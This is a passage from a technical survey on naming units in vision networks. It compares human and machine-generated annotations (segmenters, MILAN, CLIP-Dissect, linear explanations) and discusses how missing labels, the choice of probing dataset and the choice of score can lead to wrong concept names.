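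Training with concepts can also make a network more robust. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training and reassigned the backgrounds for testing. The standard network had an error of 62.7%, and the joint bottleneck had an error of 48.2%. Attributes such as wing colour appear in many species and therefore on many backgrounds, which makes the background less useful for predicting them.

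Broden's masks work for any existing network, but a bottleneck's labels shape only the network trained on them, and adding a concept means more training. Because the bottleneck is a different network, training one to replace a hospital's current X-ray classifier would not show what that classifier has learned.

Hill and colleagues combine the two approaches. They train a concept embedding model on coarse labels such as "contains vegetables", then search that concept's vectors for recurring patterns, which may correspond to onions or carrots. They use the patterns as labels to train a second model with finer concepts. Nobody has to label onions in the training images, but a person still has to look at examples of each pattern and name it.

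## Pretrained models as annotators

Pretrained models can replace human labels in the probing data. A segmentation model can draw masks, or a model trained on images and text can supply words for images or units.

### Masks from a fixed vocabulary

In their 2020 study of VGG-16, Bau and colleagues used a segmentation network trained on ADE20K to label held-out photographs from Places365. They then computed IoU much as in Network Dissection, but with the segmenter's output in place of the human mask and an activation threshold of 1% instead of 0.5%.

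The segmenter could mark 335 objects, 1,452 parts, 25 materials and 11 colours. A program generated 1,340 of the parts by adding the top, bottom, left and right halves of each object's bounding box as separate classes, so only about 112 part names came from annotators. The generated classes make it possible to identify a unit that responds to the top half of a lamp, although nobody had labelled the tops of lamps. In VGG-16's last convolutional layer, units matched 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

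Machine-generated masks also allow some experiments that people could hardly label by hand. Bau and colleagues studied a network that generates pictures of churches. When they removed the 20 units that best matched trees, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3% across 10,000 generated pictures. Those pictures did not exist before the experiment, so nobody could have outlined the trees in advance.

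The segmenter was not very accurate. Its mean IoU with human masks was 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. If its mask for "lamp" has an IoU of 0.234 with the real lamps, a unit that fires on exactly the lamp pixels would score 0.234 instead of 1. This is still far above the cut-off of 0.04, so the unit would probably keep the label "lamp".

An error is more serious when the unit and the segmenter both make it. Suppose the images contain 100 pixels of arcade machines and 100 pixels of storage tanks, and the segmenter labels both "arcade machine".

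| Unit fires on | IoU with a correct mask | IoU with the segmenter's mask |
|---|---|---|
| arcade machines only | 1 | 0.5 |
| arcade machines and tanks | 0.5 | 1 |

The segmenter's mask makes the confused unit look perfect and the correct unit look mediocre. Human annotators also make mistakes, but they are less likely to confuse the same things the network does.

### Masks for any list of words

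A segmenter of this kind can only use names from its training data. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin replace it with open-vocabulary segmentation. Their segmenter, CAT-Seg, builds on a vision-language model that converts images and text into comparable vectors, so it can match image regions with words for which it never saw a mask. The procedure has three steps:

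1. The user writes one or more lists of concepts, for example one of objects and one of colours.
2. For each list, the segmenter gives every pixel in the probing images the concept that fits it best.
3. A search finds the logical formula whose mask best overlaps with the unit's activity, as in Compositional Explanations.

Each pixel gets only one label per list, so the user needs several lists to get the overlapping labels that make AND and NOT useful.

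The user can also revise the lists after seeing the results. One unit in a scene classifier had a formula about trade names and brands, but its images suggested that it responded to shops or shop windows, which ADE20K does not label. La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing concepts and generated new masks. The search then included them in the formula, and the IoU rose. With human masks, somebody would have had to outline shops throughout the probing dataset. A user cannot force a concept into the formula this way, because the search drops it if alternatives fit better.

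### Human and machine masks on the same images

La Rosa and Gilpin first tested whether machine-generated masks make the formulas worse. They described the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, using ADE20K's photographs and list of concepts. As in Clustered Compositional Explanations, they divided each unit's activations into five ranges and found a formula of up to three concepts for each range.

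| Activation range | IoU, human masks | IoU, machine masks | Concepts in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.219 | 0.212 | 86% |
| 2 | 0.132 | 0.130 | 91% |
| 3 | 0.102 | 0.105 | 82% |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 70% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.070 | 0.079 | 56% |

The scores are about equal in every range. At the highest activations, machine masks score 0.009 higher, which is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.044 between units.

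The study scores each formula against the masks that produced it, so equal scores do not show that the machine masks are as correct as the human ones. An IoU of 0.079 means that the units agree slightly more with the segmenter than with human annotators. The segmenter may mark objects that the annotators missed, or it may make some of the same mistakes as the classifier.

The last column is more informative. Agreement is high in the lowest ranges, but many formulas there are uninformative default lists. At the highest activations, where the formulas are most specific, 44% of the concepts differ.

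Some of these differences hardly matter. For one unit, human masks gave "CD player" and machine masks gave "video player", which probably refer to the same kind of box. La Rosa and Gilpin attribute about 12% of all concepts to such differences in the level of detail, or to pairs like "mountain" and "hill" that nearly always appear together. Another 17% involve concepts that appear together in more than half of the relevant images, and the remaining 19% involve concepts that seldom or never do. (These shares are approximate, since they add up to slightly more than 44%.) Changing the annotator may therefore change what the unit appears to detect for up to a fifth of the concepts. Some differences were errors by the segmenter, which often labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines.

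La Rosa and Gilpin repeated the comparison on other annotated datasets, with 50 units each. The table gives the mean IoU for the highest activations.

| Probing images | Human masks | Machine masks |
|---|---|---|
| ADE20K with 847 concepts | 0.098 | 0.103 |
| COCO-Stuff | 0.078 | 0.080 |
| Pascal-Context | 0.077 | 0.079 |
| Mapillary Vistas | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Cityscapes | 0.050 | 0.045 |
| VOC2012 | 0.077 | 0.051 |

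VOC2012 is the exception, and four other open-vocabulary segmenters also scored well below the human masks on it. This is probably because VOC2012 names only 20 kinds of object. Human annotators leave a wall unlabelled if "wall" is not on the list, but the segmenter must label every pixel, so it may label the wall "sofa". La Rosa and Gilpin acknowledge that an incomplete list leads to such errors. They recommend adding catch-all words such as "background" and "other", although some segmenters do not handle these well.

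### Bird photographs without masks

Machine masks are most useful where suitable human masks do not exist. La Rosa and Gilpin studied 2,048 units in a ResNet-50 trained to recognise the species in the Caltech-UCSD Birds photographs. They compared three sources of masks: human masks from ADE20K, used with ADE20K's own photographs; a fixed-vocabulary segmenter trained on COCO; and their open-vocabulary method. They ran both segmenters on the bird photographs.

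| Source of masks | IoU | Share of the unit's activity inside the formula's mask | Share of the formula's mask on which the unit fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, on ADE20K images | 0.052 | 14% | 10% |
| Fixed vocabulary | 0.029 | 67% | 3% |
| Open vocabulary | 0.077 | 19% | 13% |

The fixed-vocabulary segmenter has a label for "bird" but not for the species or their markings. In the highest activation range, its masks contain on average two thirds of the units' activity, but the units fire on only 3% of the area the masks cover. The label "bird" is correct but does not distinguish one unit from another.

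The borrowed masks fail for a different reason. IoU can be high even when the probing dataset is unsuitable for the network. A bird classifier still produces activations for photographs of rooms and streets, and the search returns the best match. The best-aligned concepts included "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22. A human had outlined the pool tables correctly, but they do not help explain how the network recognises birds.

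This comparison changes both the images and the annotator, so the gap between 0.052 and 0.077 does not measure the quality of machine masks alone. The gap also depends on the segmenter, since the other four open-vocabulary models scored between 0.042 and 0.068, and the weakest scored below the borrowed human masks. All five used a concept list that La Rosa and Gilpin had refined for CAT-Seg, which probably helped CAT-Seg come first.

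The bird experiment relied on human knowledge, although it is described as "unannotated". La Rosa and Gilpin did not use the dataset's annotations, but they took their concepts from the categories in its annotation scheme, including species, body parts, colours, shapes and patterns. Somebody who knew birds had already decided which properties were worth recording. The wording also needed care, because "bird's wing" produced better masks than "wing".

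A high IoU cannot show whether the segmenter recognises a black-footed albatross. The dataset's species labels would allow a partial check, since a region marked "black-footed albatross" in a photograph of a crow must be wrong. But the labels could not show whether the segmenter had marked the correct part of the bird.

### Ratings of the formulas

La Rosa and Gilpin also recruited 100 people with experience of AI evaluation tasks and excluded three who finished suspiciously fast. Participants saw a formula and images with a unit's active regions exposed. They rated, from 1 (none) to 5 (all), how many of the formula's concepts were aligned (present in those regions), precise (at the right level of detail) and relevant (useful for the classifier's task).

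| Classifier | Source of masks | Aligned | Precise | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | Human | 3.53 | 2.98 | 3.13 |
| Scenes | Fixed vocabulary | 3.10 | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Scenes | Open vocabulary | 3.53 | 3.19 | 3.34 |
| Birds | Human, on ADE20K images | 3.17 | 3.08 | 1.51 |
| Birds | Fixed vocabulary | 3.83 | 3.22 | 2.59 |
| Birds | Open vocabulary | 3.32 | 3.27 | 4.30 |

For the scene classifier, human and open-vocabulary masks did about equally well, with no statistically significant difference. For the bird classifier, the open-vocabulary formulas were rated by far the most relevant, but the ratings partly reflect the vocabulary, because any list of species and plumage colours sounds relevant to bird recognition, even when it does not fit the unit.

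The fixed-vocabulary method ranked first on alignment, the better test of fit, because its formulas always included "bird" and the photographs were of birds. Participants seemed reluctant to mark "bird" down as imprecise even when the exposed regions showed only heads or wings. They also rated different units for each method, 20 per classifier, which may explain some of the differences between methods. La Rosa and Gilpin themselves recommend relying mainly on quantitative measures.

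### Segmenters that can answer "none"

A segmenter that accepts any word may still fail to find what the word describes. Someone could now ask for masks of "vertical rails", the concept missing from Broden, but La Rosa and Gilpin report that current models are weak on patterns. Developers usually train these models with phrases such as "a photo of a cat", which suit objects better than abstract properties.

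Long lists are also a problem. The segmenter stores a score for every word at every pixel, which takes 10 gigabytes for 10,000 words and a 500 × 500 pixel image at four bytes per score. Words in the same list also compete, so a cat may be labelled "animal" or "cat" depending on the segmenter's training, and adding one word can change the masks for all the others.

Meta's segmenter SAM 3 accepts short noun phrases such as "yellow school bus" and marks every matching object (*SAM 3*, 2025). *CoCo-SAM3* (2026) describes SAM 3's output as a separate mask for each phrase, plus a score for whether the concept is present in the image. A pixel could therefore belong to both "cat" and "animal", or to no concept. This would suit logical formulas and avoid labelling walls as sofas, although researchers do not yet seem to have used SAM 3 to name units.

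The presence score can also cause missed detections. In *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects*, Wu, Liu and Zhen (2026) tested phrases for things that are not ordinary objects, such as "transparent object", and studied regions such as shadows and camouflaged animals. Part of SAM 3 responded to many of these concepts, but a low presence score could block every detection. If a unit responded to shadows, SAM 3 might return empty masks for "shadow", and the unit would get another name. Wu and colleagues corrected this by training a copy of part of the model, with a separate component that learned from verified examples of absent concepts, so the correction itself required more labels.

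### Descriptions learned from people

Segmenters still need a list of candidate names. MILAN, which Hernandez and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, generates a description instead. The researchers collected about 20,000 units from seven networks. For each unit, they took the 15 images that activated it most and left only the active regions visible. Three people per unit then described what those regions had in common, which produced about 60,000 descriptions.

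A model trained on these descriptions estimates $p(d \mid E)$, the probability that a person would write description $d$ for a set of image regions $E$. A second model estimates $p(d)$, the probability that a person would use that description for any unit. MILAN generates 50 candidates and picks the one with the highest value of

$$\log p(d \mid E) - 0.2 \log p(d).$$

The second term favours specific descriptions. Suppose a unit fires on grass near animals. "Green things" has a probability of 0.10 for this unit and 0.05 in general, while "grass near animals" has probabilities of 0.06 and 0.001. An ordinary caption model would output "green things". MILAN selects "grass near animals" because it scores −1.43, higher than the −1.70 for "green things".

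MILAN was tested on unfamiliar networks by training it without one network's units and comparing its descriptions of those units with human ones. The comparison used BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38 on four networks, compared with 0.21 to 0.25 for Network Dissection and 0.01 to 0.03 for Compositional Explanations. BERTScore favours MILAN, which was trained on the same kind of sentence as the human descriptions, and gives formulas lower scores because they don't read like sentences.

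Free text can capture properties that a list of nouns would miss. In a ResNet-18, removing units whose descriptions had many adjectives or prepositions hurt accuracy more than removing random units. Descriptions can also help identify units worth changing. Hernandez and colleagues trained a classifier on images, half of which had the correct class name printed in a corner, then tested it on images with random names. They searched the descriptions for "text", "word" or "letter" and found 300 matching units. Accuracy was 58.8% before any were deleted, and deleting 13 of them raised it by 4.9 percentage points. The gain was 3.1 points when they chose the number to delete without using the misleading test images.

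In another experiment, MILAN's descriptions helped the researchers find 142 face units in 12 classifiers trained on photographs with blurred faces, compared with 213 in classifiers of the same designs trained on ordinary photographs.

MILAN's mistakes reflect its training. It described a unit that responded partly to brass instruments as "noodle dishes", called sea life "similar color patterns", and sometimes described the surroundings instead of the active region. A newer model trained on the same human descriptions did only slightly better. *DeViL* (2023) reports an average BERTScore of 0.382 for its model, compared with 0.362 for MILAN.

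### Word lists scored by CLIP

CLIP-Dissect uses the vision-language model CLIP to score how well every candidate word fits every probing image. It then finds the word whose scores most closely follow the unit's activity, so it needs no descriptions of units. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Photograph | Unit's activation | "stripes" | "zebra" | "grass" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zebra on grass | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
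| striped shirt | 8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| lawn | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| mug | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The unit gets the name "stripes". Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) note in *CoSy* that the actual matching score is a softened version of MILAN's.

The method can use any collection of unlabelled photographs as a probing dataset, so the dataset can match the network's training data. However, like other methods based on whole images, it loses information about location within the image.

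### Weighted lists of concepts

MILAN and CLIP-Dissect focus on the images that activate a unit most. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much this focus leaves out. They switched off each unit of a ResNet-50 in turn and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on 50,000 ImageNet photographs.

| Most strongly activating images | Share of the unit's total effect |
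|---|---|
| 15 (as in MILAN) | 0.3% |
| 100 (as in CLIP-Dissect) | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 10.2% |
| 5,000 | 31.4% |
| 25,000 | 77.5% |

A description of the top 15 images can be accurate and still cover almost none of what the unit does for the network.

Oikarinen and Weng describe a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. If an image has a 90% probability of showing a dog and 10% of showing a cat, the predicted activation is 3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1 = 2.9. They fit the weights by regression over the whole range of activations, using at most ten concepts.

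The probabilities can come from human labels, which they call "the ideal case", or from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. SigLIP produces a similarity $s$ between an image and a word, which they convert into a probability:

$$P = \sigma\big(a(s + b)\big).$$

The parameters $a$ and $b$, which adjust SigLIP's scores, were chosen to match ImageNet's human labels, supplemented with broader categories from WordNet. The pseudo-labels can cover concepts without human labels, but the adjustment then relies on SigLIP's scores for those concepts behaving like its scores for ImageNet's classes.

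One unit in the last block of ResNet-50 responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower activations. A method that used only the images with the highest activations would have missed the animals.

To evaluate the descriptions, Oikarinen and Weng had a second model predict each unit's activity on new images from the description alone. They then replaced the unit's real activations with these predictions to see how well the network still worked. On this test, linear explanations scored more than three times as high as earlier methods. In a later crowd-sourced comparison, Oikarinen and colleagues found that linear explanations were the best overall.

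Checking descriptions with a second model matters because an annotator would repeat its own mistakes. If SigLIP confused wolves with huskies and also did the checking, a description based on that confusion would still appear to predict the unit's activity well. Oikarinen and Weng therefore used different models for annotation and checking, but both were versions of SigLIP adjusted to the same ImageNet labels. Human raters provide a more independent check.

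### Models that run experiments

The methods above use only the images in the probing dataset, but MAIA, the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent, can make new ones. Oikarinen and colleagues describe it as a language model with tools for viewing a unit's top images, generating images and editing existing ones. It could, for example, generate an image of a roll of toilet tissue on a plain background to test whether a "toilet tissue" unit responds to the tissue or to bathrooms.

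Despite this flexibility, agents are not yet the best at naming units. In the crowd-sourced comparison, linear explanations outperformed recent methods based on language models. An agent also depends on several annotators, since the image generator has to draw the concept correctly and the language model has to interpret the results. Inaccurate images may be a modest problem for common objects. Kopf and colleagues found that four classifiers responded in much the same way to generated and real images of 50 ImageNet classes.

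In *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (2026), Lad, Franke and colleagues applied a similar loop to 438 neurons in the visual area V1 of macaque monkeys and 205 in V4, a later area. Working with the animals directly would have limited the number of images, so they used networks trained to predict each neuron's responses.

1. They ran 1.2 million ImageNet photographs through these networks and kept the 15 that most excited each neuron and the 15 that most suppressed it.
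2. Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote detailed captions of the photographs, then a short hypothesis about the neuron based on the captions.
3. An image generator drew new pictures from the hypothesis, and the predictive networks estimated the neuron's response to them.

In V4, the new pictures pushed 96.1% of neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images, compared with about 10% for random photographs. No one had named a neuron or labelled a picture for this purpose. Words were less effective at suppressing neurons in V1, where only 56% fell below the 5th percentile. Lad and colleagues suggest that language may not describe the simple visual features in V1 well.

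This test, like the one-sided scores in the pet example, can show that images matching a description excite the neuron, but not that the description covers everything the neuron responds to.

### Features found first and named later

Polysemantic units are hard to name whoever supplies the labels. A sparse autoencoder tries to solve this by finding better directions in a layer before anyone names them. It is a small network that converts a layer's activations $x$ into a longer list of features $z$, most of them zero, and then reconstructs $x$ from them:

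$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x + b_1), \qquad \hat{x} = W_2 z + b_2.$$

The autoencoder's training rewards accurate reconstruction and few active features. Suppose unit 1 fires on both lamps and grass, while unit 2 fires only on lamps. A lamp of strength 2 gives the activations (2, 2), and grass of strength 3 gives (3, 0). The autoencoder can learn one feature equal to unit 2, which responds only to lamps, and another equal to unit 1 minus unit 2, which responds only to grass.

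None of this requires labels, but the resulting features have only numbers, not names. To name them, a researcher treats each feature like a unit and applies one of the methods already described. There are more features than units, so automatic naming is particularly attractive.

Doumanoglou and colleagues find directions differently but face the same problem. Their method groups activations from unlabelled images by direction and favours directions that affect the network's predictions. It then names these directions by using an annotated dataset with Network Dissection, which can score any direction that produces a map. They acknowledge that gaps in the annotation may lower the scores of directions found without labels. A feature for the vertical rails of a cradle could be consistent and still score low because no mask matches it.

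The advantage of separating discovery from naming is that, unlike in Net2Vec, the annotation doesn't determine which features the researcher finds, and the researcher can still study features that have no name. But the features give no semantic feedback until a person or a model describes them.

### Where the labels went

Pretrained annotators remove most of the manual work for someone analysing a network. La Rosa and Gilpin got bird-specific formulas for 2,048 units without outlining any bird parts by hand, and extending the vocabulary took a few typed words and some computing time. The labels used to train an annotator also benefit every later study that uses it.

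Human masks are also imperfect. Annotators overlook lamps and disagree about where a hill becomes a mountain. La Rosa and Gilpin argue that bias is as difficult to detect in human annotations as in machine masks. On this view, a pretrained model is another imperfect annotator, but it is faster and can learn new words.

Yet each of these annotators learned from material that people had labelled or described.

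| Method | Human material behind the annotator |
|---|---|
| Dissection with a segmenter (2020) | ADE20K's hand-drawn masks |
| Open-vocabulary formulas | images paired with text, and segmentation datasets |
| MILAN | 60,000 descriptions of units |
| CLIP-Dissect | images paired with text |
| Linear explanations with SigLIP | images paired with text, and ImageNet's labels |

Labels that trained a second network count as annotation dependence under Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas's definition, whether or not the user ever sees them.

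The training data also affects the results. La Rosa and Gilpin's fixed-vocabulary segmenter and one of their five open-vocabulary segmenters were both trained on COCO and used the same underlying vision network. At the scene classifier's highest activations, these two had almost identical IoU scores of 0.065 and 0.064, while the other four scored between 0.075 and 0.082. Although the open-vocabulary model could accept any word, it was still limited by what it had learned to recognise.

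It is therefore more likely that the dependence on annotated data has moved than that it has ended. For everyday objects this may matter little in practice, because existing labels are plentiful and a user can spot an error, such as a sofa-shaped wall, by looking at a few masks. It matters more for specialised images. The training data of a segmenter built for everyday photographs may not include aneurysms like those in Kim and colleagues' retina test, but the segmenter would still return a mask if prompted, and only someone who could have drawn that mask by hand would know whether to trust it.

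## Missing labels, wrong labels and the choice of probing data

A naming method returns the best-scoring concept in its vocabulary, even when none is right. Even if the calculation is correct, the name can be wrong for at least four reasons.

| Cause | What could happen to a lamp unit | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is not in the vocabulary | It gets the name of something near lamps, such as "table" | a new label |
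| Annotators labelled only some instances of the concept | "lamp" scores too low | more complete labels |
| The probing images differ from the training images | the photographs show few lamps of the kind the network learned | photographs closer to the training data |
| Two concepts always occur together | "lamp" and "bedside table" get the same score | photographs that show one without the other |

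### A lamp unit without the word "lamp"

In the lamp example from the background section, the unit fires on 1,000 pixels, the lamp covers 4,000 and the two share 600, for an IoU of 0.136. If these numbers are totals over many photographs and annotators missed half of the lamps at random, the labelled area falls to 2,000 pixels and the overlap to 300. The IoU then drops to 300/2,700, or 0.111, even though the unit has not changed.

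The drop is small because the unlabelled lamps also leave the union. If annotators label a share $q$ of the lamps, the score is

$$\mathrm{IoU}(q) = \frac{600q}{1000 + 3400q},$$

which stays above Network Dissection's cut-off of 0.04 until they have missed about 91% of them. Missing labels do more damage to precise detectors. A unit that fired on exactly the 4,000 lamp pixels would fall from 1 to 0.5, so incomplete labels make good and mediocre detectors look more alike.

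Now suppose that "lamp" is not in the vocabulary. Of the unit's other 400 pixels, 250 fall on tables and 150 on walls. The tables cover 5,000 pixels and the walls 20,000.

| Candidate name | IoU |
|---|---|
| lamp, fully labelled | 600/4,400 = 0.136 |
| lamp, half labelled | 300/2,700 = 0.111 |
| table | 250/5,750 = 0.043 |
| wall | 150/20,850 = 0.007 |

"Table" is the best match only because the label "lamp" is missing, yet its score of 0.043 passes the cut-off. Bau and colleagues warn that a unit will not score well if it matches a concept absent from Broden. This score is low, but it would not look suspicious, because the average unit in Mu and Andreas's scene classifier scored only 0.059 with its best single concept. Their unit for vertical rails is a real case of one label standing in for a missing one.

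### Mislabelled examples

Labels can also be wrong. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) used 170 concepts that other researchers had built from cropped Broden images. They tested whether SigLIP could separate each concept's positive examples from its negative ones, expecting to find concepts that SigLIP did not recognise. When they looked at the images for the worst-performing concepts, they found that wrong labels had caused the poor results. They discarded 27 concepts (16%), including "clock", "mouth" and "bedroom".

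The errors may have come from the cropping rather than from Broden's annotators. The true number could also be higher than 27, because Tokas and colleagues manually checked only the concepts that performed poorly. A method such as TCAV would not reveal the problem, since it can fit a "clock" vector to any photographs, whatever they show.

### Two collections, two sets of names

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how much the probing dataset matters while keeping the network and method fixed. They used Network Dissection to name the units of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, once with the 19,733 ADE20K images in Broden and once with the 10,103 Pascal images.

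Of the 123 units that received a name from each dataset, 60 had two very different names according to the paper's main text, but 69 did according to its appendix.

| Unit | Name from ADE20K (IoU) | Name from Pascal (IoU) |
|---|---|---|
| 257 | tent (0.042) | bus (0.279) |
| 9 | plant (0.082) | potted plant (0.194) |
| 435 | runway (0.071) | airplane (0.189) |
| 239 | pool table (0.069) | horse (0.171) |
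| 446 | pool table (0.193) | TV (0.086) |

Some of these units might respond to both concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked the 69 units and found only seven with an IoU above 0.04 for both names. This doesn't fully rule out that the others respond to both, because a concept that is rare in a dataset has a low maximum IoU there. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20K images, so a unit that responded to dogs and sofas could easily fail the check on ADE20K.

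The two datasets also have different vocabularies, so this comparison changes both the available concept names and the photographs. To avoid that problem, Ramaswamy and colleagues also trained TCAV vectors for the same 32 concepts on each dataset. The vectors detected their concepts well, but the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for a concept was only about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Some of this difference may be noise from fitting the vectors. Comparing vectors trained on two halves of one dataset would reveal such noise.

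Pascal's bedroom photographs tend to be close views of a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20K's show the full room. To measure how well each dataset represents what the scene network learned, Ramaswamy and colleagues retrained the network's last layer to reproduce its original predictions on the probing images. The retrained layer matched 75.7% of the predictions on ADE20K and 63.7% on Pascal. For a bird classifier probed with photographs from its own dataset, the figure was 89.3%. By this measure, ADE20K is a better but still imperfect choice for the scene network.

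A unit's name can change even when the photographs come from the same source. Yan and colleagues drew 100 random samples with replacement from a probing dataset and named the units of a ResNet-50 again for each sample. Network Dissection gave more stable names than CLIP-Dissect, possibly because it uses the location of each concept.

Rare concepts need especially large samples. For the AUC score used by INVERT, Yan and colleagues derive a margin of error proportional to

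$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)\,n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of images and $\rho$ is the share that show the concept. A concept found in one image in 1,000 therefore needs about 250 times as many images as one found in half of them.

A stable name can still be wrong. If "lamp" is missing from the vocabulary, "table" could be chosen in all 100 samples. Yan and colleagues also offer a method that returns a set of likely names with a guaranteed chance of including the right one, but the guarantee depends on the right name being in the vocabulary.

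### Concepts that are harder than the classes

An explanation such as "the network recognises bathrooms by their toilets" suggests that the network can recognise toilets. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this assumption by training a linear classifier for each concept on the features of a ResNet-18. They scored the classifiers with normalised average precision, which allows fair comparison between common and rare labels.

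The median score was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes of Places365. For the bird dataset, it was 2.3% for attributes and 65.9% for species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, higher than all five concepts that an existing method used to explain it. Those concepts ranged from "toilet" (39.9%) to "screen door" (9.6%). Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class being explained.

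However, the comparison favours the classes, because the scene network had learned them from 1.6 million photographs, while the concept classifiers had at most about 20,000. Incomplete labels would also make a concept seem harder than it is, because a classifier that correctly found an unlabelled toilet would be marked wrong. A network could also benefit from an unreliable toilet detector by combining its output with other evidence. The low scores are therefore a good reason to doubt an explanation, but they do not prove it wrong.

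### How many concepts people can handle

Ramaswamy and colleagues also recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants saw a photograph and marked which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts it showed. A program used their answers to calculate a score for each of four scene classes, and the participants guessed which class the network had predicted. A fourth group saw ten example photographs per class instead of concepts.

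| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per photograph | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

For the three concept groups, the last column shows how often participants' answers gave the network's class the highest score. The researchers chose photographs for which this figure would have been 100% if participants had recognised every concept. Concepts offered little advantage over example photographs, and results varied widely between participants.

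When asked how many concepts they would like in an explanation, 82% of participants chose 8, 16 or 32, and 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32. This limit applies to the number of weighted concepts listed in an explanation, not to the size of the vocabulary from which a method picks one name.

People who were asked directly about 32 concepts missed 43% of those present. Trained annotators should do better, but a dataset with hundreds of concepts is likely to have missing labels.

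### Concepts that always occur together

Image-level labels cannot separate a lamp from a bedside table that always appears with it, just as they could not separate toilets from toilet tissue. Without masks, a researcher can test each candidate name for a unit on new images. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a ResNet-18 unit whose most activating images suggested two names, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". In the test, the first had an activation rate of 0.26 and the second 0.98. The beards were probably a common feature of the curly-haired animals in the most activating images.

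Zaigrajew and colleagues instead use an image-editing model to change or remove the named object while leaving the rest of the scene. When they did this to a barometer, the activation of the unit named "barometer" fell. If the activation had stayed the same, the unit would probably have been responding to the surroundings.

### Scores that miss a wrong name

The score a method uses also affects whether it detects names that are too broad or too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues propose two tests for such scores in their work on evaluating neuron explanations. Both tests start with the correct labels for a unit. One removes half of them at random, and the other adds random labels until there are twice as many. A reliable score should fall in both cases.

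The lamp example shows how a score can fail. The photograph has 50,000 pixels, so 4,000 extra "lamp" pixels placed at random would cover about 35 of the 400 pixels where the unit fires outside the lamp.

| Score | Correct labels | Half removed | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the unit's pixels labelled "lamp" | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Share of "lamp" pixels on which the unit fires | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
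| IoU | 0.136 | 0.111 | 0.076 |

The first score rises when the labels become too broad, the second doesn't change when half of the labels are missing, and only IoU falls in both cases.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores on units from vision and language models. The next table gives the percentage of units for which each score fell noticeably. A score passed if this percentage exceeded 90% in both tests and in versions of them with simulated units.

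| Score | Half removed | Doubled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of firing inputs that show the concept | 99% | 0% | fails |
| Share of inputs with the concept on which the unit fires | 46% | 100% | fails |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | fails |
| AUC, as used by INVERT | 53% | 100% | fails |
| Mean activation difference | 60% | 99% | fails |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | passes |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | passes |
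| Area under the precision-recall curve | 96% | 99% | passes |

Cosine similarity and the F1-score, which ranks names in the same order as IoU, also pass. Most failures occur with rare concepts, because inputs that neither show the concept nor activate the unit are numerous enough to dominate many scores. Replacing the random extra labels with real broader categories gave nearly the same results.

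Oikarinen and colleagues also used units with known functions, such as a classifier's outputs, to check how well each score ranks correct names above incorrect ones. Correlation did best, at 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.81 for IoU and 0.76 for INVERT's AUC. Correlation uses the full range of activations, while IoU reduces them to yes or no.

A score that passes these tests is still vulnerable to incomplete annotation. It has to fall when labels are removed, and it cannot distinguish a narrow concept, such as "desk lamp", from "lamp" with half of its labels missing. Improving the score therefore does not remove the need for better labels.

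### Names tested on generated images

In CoSy, Kopf and colleagues avoid the need for labelled photographs by giving a unit's description to an image generator. They then compare the unit's activations on the generated images with its activations on ordinary photographs. One of their measures is the AUC for telling the two sets apart. For output units with known classes, the AUC was 0.98 or 0.99 with the correct names and 0.44 to 0.49 with random names.

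They then tested 50 hidden units in each of six networks. INVERT scored between 0.73 and 0.96, CLIP-Dissect between 0.78 and 0.95, and MILAN between 0.44 and 0.65, which is close to chance. In a separate test on ResNet-18, FALCON was also near chance, and names for earlier layers were generally worse than names for later ones.

MILAN's result is hard to interpret because a low score could mean that the description is wrong or that the generator failed. MILAN had matched human descriptions better than Network Dissection did, but many of its descriptions, such as "white areas" and "similar patterns", are difficult to draw. INVERT has an advantage because it chooses names by AUC.

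CoSy's two measures, AUC and mean activation difference, both fail the test with missing labels. For the unit that fires on pets, generated pictures of dogs would all activate the unit, so "dog" would score about as well as "pet". Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this to the generated data, which provides examples of the concept but does not show which ordinary photographs contain it. CoSy can therefore show that a name is unrelated to the unit, but it is weak evidence that a name is broad enough.

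### Ratings across the full range of activations

Oikarinen and colleagues used crowd-sourcing to estimate how well the presence of a named concept correlates with a unit's activation across all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. Having three people check every photograph would have cost about $600 for each pair of unit and name.

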